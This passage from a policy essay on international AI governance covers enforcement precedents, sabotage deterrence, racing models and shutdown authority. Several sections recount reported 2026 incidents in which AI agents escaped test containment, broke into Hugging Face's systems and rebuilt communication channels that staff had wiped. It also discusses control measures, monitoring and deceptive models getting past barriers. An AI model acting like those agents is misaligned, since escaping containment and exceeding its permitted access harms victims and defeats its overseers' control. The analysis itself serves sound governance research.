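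In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing the country the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month, both without the Council's authorisation. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, which made it much harder for inspectors to check what remained.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has had trouble responding to breaches. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators who were identifying who was responsible. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that stricter measures failed in the Security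 Council, where Syria had Russia's support.

Russia has faced even less. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but Wasil points out that the organisation opened no official investigation. Its strongest tool is a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice, which a member state has to request. No member state requested one between 1997 and 2024.

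The UN Security Council could sanction a smaller country whose laboratory broke an AI agreement, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, could veto sanctions against themselves. Governments could avoid the veto by applying trade penalties themselves, such as the chip restrictions Belfield proposed. These would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. Wasil doesn't expect steady compliance from anyone, but he thinks an agreement can still be worthwhile if it gives researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI.

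### What punishment can change

Deterrence works on someone who knows the rule, expects to suffer for breaking it and can choose to obey. The Syrian government and a criminal gang both fit this description. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported its intruder to the police but ended the intrusion by cutting the agents off. An arrest or a fine would have come after the danger had passed, and would not have stopped the agents if they had still been running.

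The Morris worm of 1988 shows the difference between sanctions and technical containment. In November of that year Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He said he had meant no damage, but a design mistake made it copy itself far more often than he intended, and it slowed thousands of machines. Programmers at several universities took it apart and circulated fixes within days. In 1990, long after the worm was gone, a court sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine of $10,050, which may have discouraged imitators.

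Somebody always decides how carefully to build and test a system, and penalties affect that decision. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of losing control of an agent and could cut that to 1% by spending $20 million a year on better containment. An escape would cost the developer $100 million and its victims $1.4 billion.

- If the developer pays only its own losses, better containment saves it 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million a year, so it does not buy it.
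- If it must also compensate the victims, better containment saves it 0.04 × $1.5 billion = $60 million a year, so it does.

Any penalty above $400 million would be enough in this example. Similarly, a state that expects to pay for its companies' accidents has a reason to supervise them. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests making market access depend on compliance with global standards.

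The example assumes that the developer estimates its risk correctly, but the main reason to worry about loss of control is that it may not. If it believes the chance of an escape is 0.5% and that better containment would cut this to 0.1%, the prospect of paying full compensation justifies spending at most 0.004 × $1.5 billion = $6 million a year on that containment, and the developer doesn't buy it. Compensation also stops working as an incentive once the damage exceeds what the company could pay.

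A penalty for missing safeguards would avoid both problems. If inspectors check every year and the fine for inadequate containment is $25 million, a developer will pay the $20 million for containment however safe it believes its model to be. Inspectors would need evidence only of whether the developer complied, and the developer would pay before anyone was hurt. The fine would also punish an escape less directly, which would give companies less reason to hide one. But someone would first have to define adequate containment.

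Sanctions on a whole country could also come too early and cut off the contact that engineers on both sides need to contain an accident.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring rivals from building superintelligence in the first place. Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, each major power, above all the United States and China, threatens to disable any rival project that looks likely to produce superintelligence. The methods range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

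MAIM is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A state that got there first might gain weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, or it might lose control of what it had built. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that sabotage is feasible because large data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground and most laboratories have lax security. They also stress that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state would act when it saw a threat coming, and could do so anonymously.

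MAIM depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, and warns that a sudden advance could catch a government off guard. Even an inspector inside a company would find it hard to measure how much of the research AI systems do. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed that states be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter". According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, his proposal assumes there is a level of progress that states can detect and interrupt in time. MAIM needs the same assumption. David Abecassis of MIRI fears that a recursion might take only days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years.

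A threat also has to make stopping more attractive than continuing. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American research institute, and his colleagues object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If success would be worth ten times the cost of trying, a government that weighs only these two things would continue unless it thought sabotage had more than a 90% chance of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow the rival, make it spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. These effects would be useful if they occur, but they fall short of deterrence.

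Some critics doubt the nuclear comparison. Wildeford criticises the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney question whether states could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that pre-emption requires neither. But a state that cannot tell who damaged its data centre may blame the wrong rival.

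*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage would require security at the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them. It also notes that past sabotage usually took place in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. A state that protected its model weights well, as plans against misuse recommend, would be harder to deter.

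Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They want states to reduce these dangers by agreeing on steps of escalation, talking regularly about red lines and introducing verification. They do not think the red lines must be precise, citing American generals who have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one. But a recursion would happen inside a laboratory, so it would be harder to notice than a cyberattack that brings down a power grid.

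*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats escalation as a real drawback of deterrence, though it accepts that racing also raises the risk of war. It adds that deterrence may be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build. The time gained could be used for safety research. But a state that wanted to stay competitive under this arrangement would need AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, and such systems might be more inclined to seek power.

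MAIM is meant to deter both misuse and loss of control, because a state would have the same reason to sabotage a rival's project whether it feared that the rival would use superintelligence for conquest or fail to control it. Even against loss of control, MAIM works by influencing a government's decision to begin the work, so the threat no longer helps once an agent has reached other companies' servers. Bombing the developer's data centre would leave the copies elsewhere running and might destroy the logs that engineers need to find them. A covert attack on a training run could also damage the monitoring that keeps the model contained, and so cause the loss of control it was supposed to prevent.

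### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, after the summer's breaches, about 400 scientists proposed an international body with a narrower job. The signatories of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and many computer security specialists. They came from 34 countries, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, and one was a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

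The scientists describe two ways to read the breaches. They may show that developers cannot yet make models behave predictably, or they may show careless security that stronger barriers would have prevented. The signatories think both are true and make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, test or deploy AI models with hacking abilities should adopt strong containment at once, and begin by disconnecting the models from the internet.
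- An international body should set standards for alignment and containment methods that allow models more access than this, and should record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failure to the body, which should eventually make them public.

A rule that a model must be disconnected is the easiest to check, but it suits testing better than ordinary use, because an agent that books travel or repairs a company's software has to reach other systems. The second recommendation is therefore harder for the new body to carry out, since it would have to decide how much freedom a model should have when nobody can reliably predict what it will do. The signatories say a containment system should balance the actions it permits against this uncertainty, and admit that finding the balance is a significant challenge.

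Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He believes that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. Containment standards would also be a sensible response to engineering failures, so his view is not an argument against them. It matters more for whether containment will work on later models. If he is right, good engineering may be enough, but a deceptive model might get past barriers that worked on its predecessors.

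Governments are less enthusiastic. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The Trump administration opposes binding rules, and NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that no American federal law specifically governs these models. Canada has shown more interest. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and the release of models and to receive incident reports, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

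The letter contains no duty to shut a system down, no emergency team and no penalty for failing to report. An earlier appeal, described in Fortune (2024), came from scientists who feared both loss of control and malicious use. They wanted each country to have an authority that responds to AI incidents, followed in the long term by an international body.

### Stopping an escaped system

A shutdown obligation would require developers to be able to stop their own systems quickly. The developers who backed the Paris Call have promised to plan for interrupting their models, but an untested plan is of little use. A developer would need an up-to-date list of every machine its agents run on and every account they can use. Someone on duty at all hours would need the authority to stop the agents without approval from a manager who may be under deadline pressure. Cloud companies would need a matching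 duty to suspend a customer's machines on request and preserve the records.

Inspectors could test all this with unannounced drills. They would ask the developer to stop a particular group of agents and would time the response, without seeing the model's weights or training methods. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also proposes registering models and setting tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that oblige a developer to act. A tripwire could trigger the shutdown before anyone argues about how serious the evidence is.

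When the developer fails, someone else has to help. The American government responded to the Morris worm by founding the first computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks, and most countries now have such teams. They warn organisations about attacks and help them repair the damage, but few have staff who know how a frontier model behaves.

The IAEA offers a precedent for sharing such scarce expertise. Wasil describes its Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information in a nuclear emergency and takes countries' requests for assistance. The centre matches these requests to specialists and equipment that governments have registered in advance, since the agency doesn't keep a large rescue force of its own. An AI centre could work the same way, with engineers on call from AI security institutes, cloud companies and developers. Some would trace the agents,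 and others would help the hospital or power company whose systems the agents had entered.

Such a team would be easiest to send to the victim, who has good reason to invite it, and harder to send to the developer. Neither an American nor a Chinese company would want engineers on loan from a rival in the other country to read its logs. The centre could keep teams from neutral countries for these cases, or let the developer's own staff carry out instructions while an outsider watches.

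The scientists' register of containment failures would be more useful if each entry recorded how long the operators took to notice the problem and how long they took to stop it. The body could then see which containment rules had failed and whether response times were improving. If those times were still measured in days, as they were in July, the body would have grounds to require more models to stay offline.

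### Who may switch it off?

Suppose an agent built by an American company runs on servers in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, and is interfering with hospitals in India. If the company can and will stop it everywhere, the legal problem is small. Otherwise, no single government has clear authority to do so. Police may not act on another state's territory without its consent, so India cannot switch off a server in Dublin. Ireland can, if its law allows officials to order a data centre to disconnect a customer who may have committed no crime.

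Governments have cooperated like this against criminals. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries, coordinated by the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust, took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of computers infected with malicious software. Each force acted under its own country's law, and the police later used the servers to remove the software from victims' machines. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime also requires its members to keep a contact point open 24 hours a day. But the convention deals with crimes, China and Russia have not joined it, and operations like the Emotet takeover take a long time to prepare.

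A government can do much more through a company on its own territory. The American order of June, for example, ended up cutting off users of two Anthropic models in every country. This is the nearest thing to an international off switch that anyone has used, and the other countries had no say in it. The United States could use the same power in a real emergency, or to pressure a government whose hospitals depend on an American model.

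An international body with the power to order shutdowns would spread that control among more states, but any of them might abuse it. A state could report a false emergency just before a rival released a new model, or use the investigation to learn where the rival keeps its servers. It could also seek to shut down systems the rival's armed forces were using. Ten false alarms a year, each stopping a training run for three days, would delay the rival by a month. A state could then use legal shutdown orders to slow a rival, as it would use covert sabotage under MAIM, but with less risk to itself.

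States could limit the damage by leaving the host country in control of any shutdown. The body would ask for particular agents to be stopped, rather than a whole data centre, and officials in the host country would carry out the request. The stop would end after three days unless renewed by a panel with no members from the host country or the state that reported the emergency. A state that had invented the emergency would pay for the losses. The review would come after the stop because the threshold for a pause needs to be low.

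If the host country still refuses the request, sanctions make more sense, because its government has made a choice, whatever caused the original accident. The United States and China can veto UN sanctions, so if either is the host, the victim may have to rely on disconnecting its own networks until the agents stop.

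## Where does racing between states fit?

Racing between states fits neither the misuse premise nor the loss-of-control premise, because governments choose to rush but nobody wants the resulting harm. Two governments may let their developers skip safety tests because each is afraid of falling behind the other. Sanctions can punish a government that breaks a rule, and engineers can sometimes contain a system that has escaped, but these remedies do little to stop a race.

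### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most discussions at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, taken by a malicious user or a careless engineer. The paper added structural risk, which comes from the circumstances and incentives under which people make decisions.

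To tell the difference, they ask whether the danger would change if one person behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user may prevent an attack, and a more patient engineer may prevent a crash. Structural risk would stay about the same, because anyone else in that position would face the same pressure. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

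One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's computer vision, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

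Regulators and courts can change such incentives within a country, but no authority above states can change them for states, so states have to agree on the change themselves. Without an agreement, an international body that looked only for misuse would find no one to blame for a race. A body that looked only for loss of control could teach developers in both countries how to contain their models, but the governments would still want the developers to finish quickly.

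### A race between two states

An example with invented numbers shows when two states would race. Each is developing a very powerful AI system and can either be careful or rush. Being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If both are careful, there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. The chance is 10% if one rushes and 20% if both do. A lone rusher finishes first 80% of the time. If both rush or both are careful, each has a 50% chance of finishing first.

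Suppose both governments value a catastrophe at 0, meaning they lose only the benefit of the technology. If both are careful, each can expect 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 58.8. If only one rushes, it can expect 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 75.6. The table gives one state's expected value in all four cases, with a catastrophe valued at 0 and at −300.

| What the two states do | Catastrophe valued at 0 | Catastrophe valued at −300 |
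|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 58.8 | 52.8 |
| This state rushes, its rival is careful | 75.6 | 45.6 |
| This state is careful, its rival rushes | 32.4 | 2.4 |
| Both rush | 48.0 | −12.0 |

At a value of 0, each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 75.6 instead of 58.8 if the rival is careful, and 48 instead of 32.4 if the rival rushes. Both states therefore rush and get 48 each, although they would have had 58.8 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At −300, each state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so neither rushes.

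Against a careful rival, rushing gains a state 16.8 but raises the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points. Rushing stops being worthwhile once the catastrophe is worse than −210, because 0.08 × 210 = 16.8. The governments' estimate of the probability matters just as much. If they value a catastrophe at −300 but think it only a tenth as likely in every case, rushing is worthwhile again.

By contrast, the more a state fears that its rival would misuse AI, the more reason it has to take risks with its own. Suppose each government expects a victorious rival to use its AI for conquest, so that being second is worth −100 instead of 20. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even with a catastrophe valued at −300, and both states end up with −60 when they could have had −6.

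The two governments may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. If one values it at 0 and the other at −300, the first rushes and the second stays careful. Both then face a 10% chance of catastrophe, half what it would be if both rushed.

### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also increases with what the teams know about each other, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that taking more risk could put it ahead.

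Armstrong and colleagues did not let the cost of a catastrophe exceed the value of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that limit. In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Four outcomes are possible, depending on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible and how bad they think a catastrophe would be:

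- Both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe too much to race.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more.
- Each wants to do whatever the other does, so they pause if they trust each other and race if they don't.
- The leader pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Their formulas show how much each belief matters. Suppose two evenly matched states expect the winner to gain everything and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Both race if they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, whether they race depends on how much they trust each other. If the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2,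 so they pause more readily.

The two-state example above does not produce the situation that depends on trust, because one rusher there creates only half as much danger as two. Suppose instead that one rusher is almost as dangerous as two and brings the chance of catastrophe to 18%. With a catastrophe valued at −300, a state whose rival is careful gets 52.8 by being careful and 14.9 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the state gets −24.5 by being careful and −12 by rushing. Each state now does better by copying the other, and inspections could be enough to keep both careful.

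Roussel and colleagues think governments may be getting closer to wanting a pause because they take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and the AI safety institutes that followed it. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and public concern does not show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against an American or Chinese victory. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model has only two players, who choose once, whereas real governments could change course as they learned more.

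### Does the race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the United States racing to build superintelligence. Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing a mistake, for three reasons.

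A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A lead sudden enough to be decisive would also leave little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of something that could defeat any army would threaten the country that built it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would gain the same advantage over their own country, which might end the democracy they had meant to protect.

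They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one in nine likely to do the same. They therefore believe verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

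They also give an example in which a state still races. In the example, the United States thinks it could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control. It thinks that if it held back, there would be a 20% chance that China would build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%, so even here the inspections would not need to be perfect.

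The weak point is the assumption that governments know the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share most of Katzke and Futerman's worries, but expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This dismissal makes a preventive war less likely and also leads governments to underestimate the risk of losing control. Such governments might still race for commercial or military reasons, which would put them in the first column of the table in the two-state example. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that trust is the obstacle in only one of their four outcomes.

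The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer. A country with a "healthy lead", he wrote, could use part of it for safety work during the most dangerous period, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not go to war to prevent it. His argument also depends on the leading government slowing down when it should, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be safe.

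Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. The United States does not consistently act as if it is racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced H200 chips to China. By contrast, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes a moratorium, points to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. One company's plan does not prove that the government has the same goal. However, Rendall and colleagues accept that China could feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

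### The 2026 calls to slow down

Several people in the AI industry asked rivals to slow down together in 2026. AI employees appealed to the American government in July, and in September Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate worldwide.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a more detailed scheme called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, train models only in data centres that inspectors audit, and open its research to the other side.

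The main objection to slowing down is that a country may lose its lead. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", President Trump declared in September. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that it was important to take actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues share Miotti's concern that better algorithms may eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware, so a pause would only buy time.

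*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to the first objection. It simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. If only the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk, the chance that its own project causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. But the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader spends longer at the most dangerous stage while the follower catches up. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition. If it continues until both have finished, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere is about 99% with or without the ceiling. The results do not count against a mutual pause, since the chance of a catastrophe is 27% under the more favourable assumption if both countries pause for a year and continue safety research.

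Several inputs behind these percentages are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the scenario as illustrative, so the comparisons between the percentages are more useful than the exact figures. The comparisons suggest that a national rule can make things worse if the rival ignores it, which is a reason for an international one.

### What a body against racing would do

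The main task of such a body would be to run mutual limits, so that no state has to slow down alone. In the two-state example with a catastrophe valued at 0, each state does better by 10.8 when both are careful than when both rush, but it can gain a further 16.8 by rushing while its rival is careful. If inspectors catch the cheat in time for the rival to rush as well, the cheat gets 48 instead of 75.6, a loss of 27.6. Being careful is therefore the better choice once the chance of catching a cheat in time is above 16.8 ÷ 27.6, or about 61%. Neither state would pay more than 10.8 for the inspections.

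The body would also collect and publish shared evidence of danger, since beliefs about the danger determine whether a state wants to race. Results produced jointly by scientists from both countries would be harder to dismiss as a rival's trick to slow the other side down. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. The body should be more careful about publishing each country's progress. Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information suggests that ranking countries by progress could make the race worse, particularly when they are nearly level. Inspectors could report whether each state is within the limit without revealing how close its laboratories are to a breakthrough.

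Finally, the body would need **timed checks**, which become stricter the longer a pause lasts. Gan's paper considers a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, and assumes that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries pause but keep installing chips, their AI models stay the same while their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began to cheat would therefore catch up faster the later it started. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal this change.

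Inspectors have to catch a cheating country before it catches up, while the leader can still respond by restarting its own work. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 1 if both race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. More frequent monitoring raises this chance but costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. With the most monitoring that both would pay for, the chance of getting caught takes 6.9 months to reach 32%. After month 18.9 of the pause, a cheating country could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so the agreement would no longer hold.

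The date moves a long way when the assumptions change, as the table shows for a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause would hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the planned restart is too close for a cheat to catch up |
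| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Plan A's five-year pause would be much longer than any of these. Gan suggests several ways to keep an agreement going, including cheaper monitoring, a quicker response and an earlier restart. A body that promised to detect any cheating within ten months would be quick enough at first but too slow after a year, when the follower needs only 8.6 months, so it would have to set a new deadline at each review.

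States could also limit the number of chips they install, because catch-up time in the model shrinks only while computing power grows. A cap on the size of training runs would not stop catch-up time from shrinking, since a country could still build up the hardware for a quick breakout. But a limit on chips would also restrict the ordinary use of AI in hospitals and offices, so governments would find it much harder to accept than a cap on training runs.

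Gan's result concerns incentives. A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating if both governments calculate as the model assumes. But a state that cheats anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected, and a state that fears a catastrophe would want a much higher chance of detection. The estimate also leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspections will expose secrets. Other researchers consider the risk to secrets a main reason why arms control is rare.

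A government that greatly fears losing control also has trouble making a believable threat to race. In the two-state example with a catastrophe valued at −300, a state stays careful even when its rival rushes, because rushing too would leave it with −12 instead of 2.4, and the rival can count on this. Gan finds the same problem when the model uses the scenario's own risks, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month mutual pause. For the first six months, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so monitoring cannot deter cheating. Safety research then makes restarting less dangerous and the threat believable, but the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10. The body would need a penalty other than more racing, such as the trade restrictions that Belfield and others propose, or states might turn to sabotage.

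## Would an institution built only against misuse be enough?

An international body that could pause training runs, judge safety cases and stop escaped agents would be expensive to run and hard to negotiate. A body that dealt only with deliberate harm would be simpler. Some prominent researchers doubt that loss of control is a separate danger that needs its own remedies. They rarely write about treaties, but their arguments together make a good case for the simpler body.

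### The case for dealing only with misuse

Evidence that an AI system could escape control and cause a catastrophe is thin. According to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Axios had reported at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents by late September 2026, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes that people first described this behaviour as agents getting round safeguards. They now cite it as evidence that more capable systems may become difficult to control, which is a much stronger claim.

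The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They argue that governments should reduce their uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, and that drastic measures against a superintelligence that never comes could make matters worse. The blogger oliviahelens summarises this advice in *AI is Not Normal Technology* and objects that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology.

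Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in September 2026, after the summer's breaches. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they call the breaches "primarily a security story". They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and want governments to identify specific risks and build defences against each. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out alone, and think biological and military risks deserve similar investment. They also find it encouraging that the agents attracted worldwide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

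Other sceptics stress that the agents had no purposes of their own. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, Yann LeCun believes OpenAI's agents did what their designers had built them to do, in improperly isolated test environments. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes the agents' behaviour as "obedience, not rebellion", since they broke out to complete a task people had set.

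An escaped AI agent has to use the same weak passwords and unpatched software flaws as a human hacker, so a hospital that fixes them is safer from both without needing to know which is trying to get in. After its own agents misbehaved in a test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still recommended ordinary cyber hygiene as the most effective protection.

Controls on chips, weights and access can also help prevent both misuse and loss of control. A register of chips shows who could train a dangerous model, whatever they intend to do with it. A model trying to copy its own weights to another server would face the same barriers as a thief, and a cloud company can suspend an escaped agent's account in the same way as a criminal's.

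Finally, states may find it easier to ban a specific misuse of AI than to agree on rules against loss of control. They have outlawed chemical and biological weapons, and in Shenzhen Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. Diplomats can write "no AI attacks on hospitals" into a treaty, whereas experts still disagree about what loss of control means. A misuse treaty would also need less access to developers' training methods, which rival states most want to protect. Separately, LeCun worries that large technology companies could shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. Rules on safety cases and resident evaluators might have that effect, because large companies can more easily afford to comply.

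### Where the sceptics' own remedies lead

Even if the breaches were only engineering failures, a body that investigates only deliberate harm would have no engineering standards to prevent them. Aviation authorities inspect aircraft for defects such as bad welds, even though aircraft have no goals.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, rejects talk of "reckless" agents as firmly as LeCun does. She blames the organisations that design the agents and don't contain them well enough. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* reports that she wants compulsory testing before release, duties to report incidents, liability for foreseeable harm, and conditions that developers must meet before releasing autonomous abilities. All of these apply to the developer, whether or not anyone meant harm. Yoshua Bengio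 disagrees with her about the cause and thinks AI agents will cheat and deceive to reach unintended goals, but he also wants prevention instead of cleaning up afterwards.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, took a similar path. In July he wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had switched its safeguards off for the test and that the system had set itself no high-level goals. But he expected the safeguards to be as easy to get past as all earlier ones. In October, after a new incident at Anthropic, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) compared the agents to cars with defective brakes, which a government can recall without accusing anyone of wanting a crash.

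Kapoor and Narayanan do not recommend stopping at misuse either. They concede that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. They expect this to achieve more than additional alignment work. They believe known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They also see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to slow frontier AI development. An international body that adopted all this would do most of what people worried about loss of control ask for, without banning superintelligence.

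Whether the agents had their own goals matters less than it seems, because the company they attacked had the same damage to repair either way. Social Europe's contributor defines agency as the ability to originate goals, and proposes testing whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. The contributor also reports that a minority of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack because they considered it "unethical". This weakens the claim that the agents were only instruments, though a model may also refuse because its developers trained it to.

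The same article reports that OpenAI's agents had learned to communicate and hack during training. Staff wiped the communication channels before the test, but the agents rebuilt them because training had rewarded the behaviour. The models had no customers to vet at that stage.

The political argument is stronger. However, negotiators took more than twenty years to agree on the ban on chemical weapons, and the ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors. By contrast, five months after Chernobyl, states adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and providing assistance. Agreeing to report an accident is much easier for a government than giving up a weapon, but the conventions show that states can agree quickly about harm that nobody intended.

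### Is the EU's AI Act enough?

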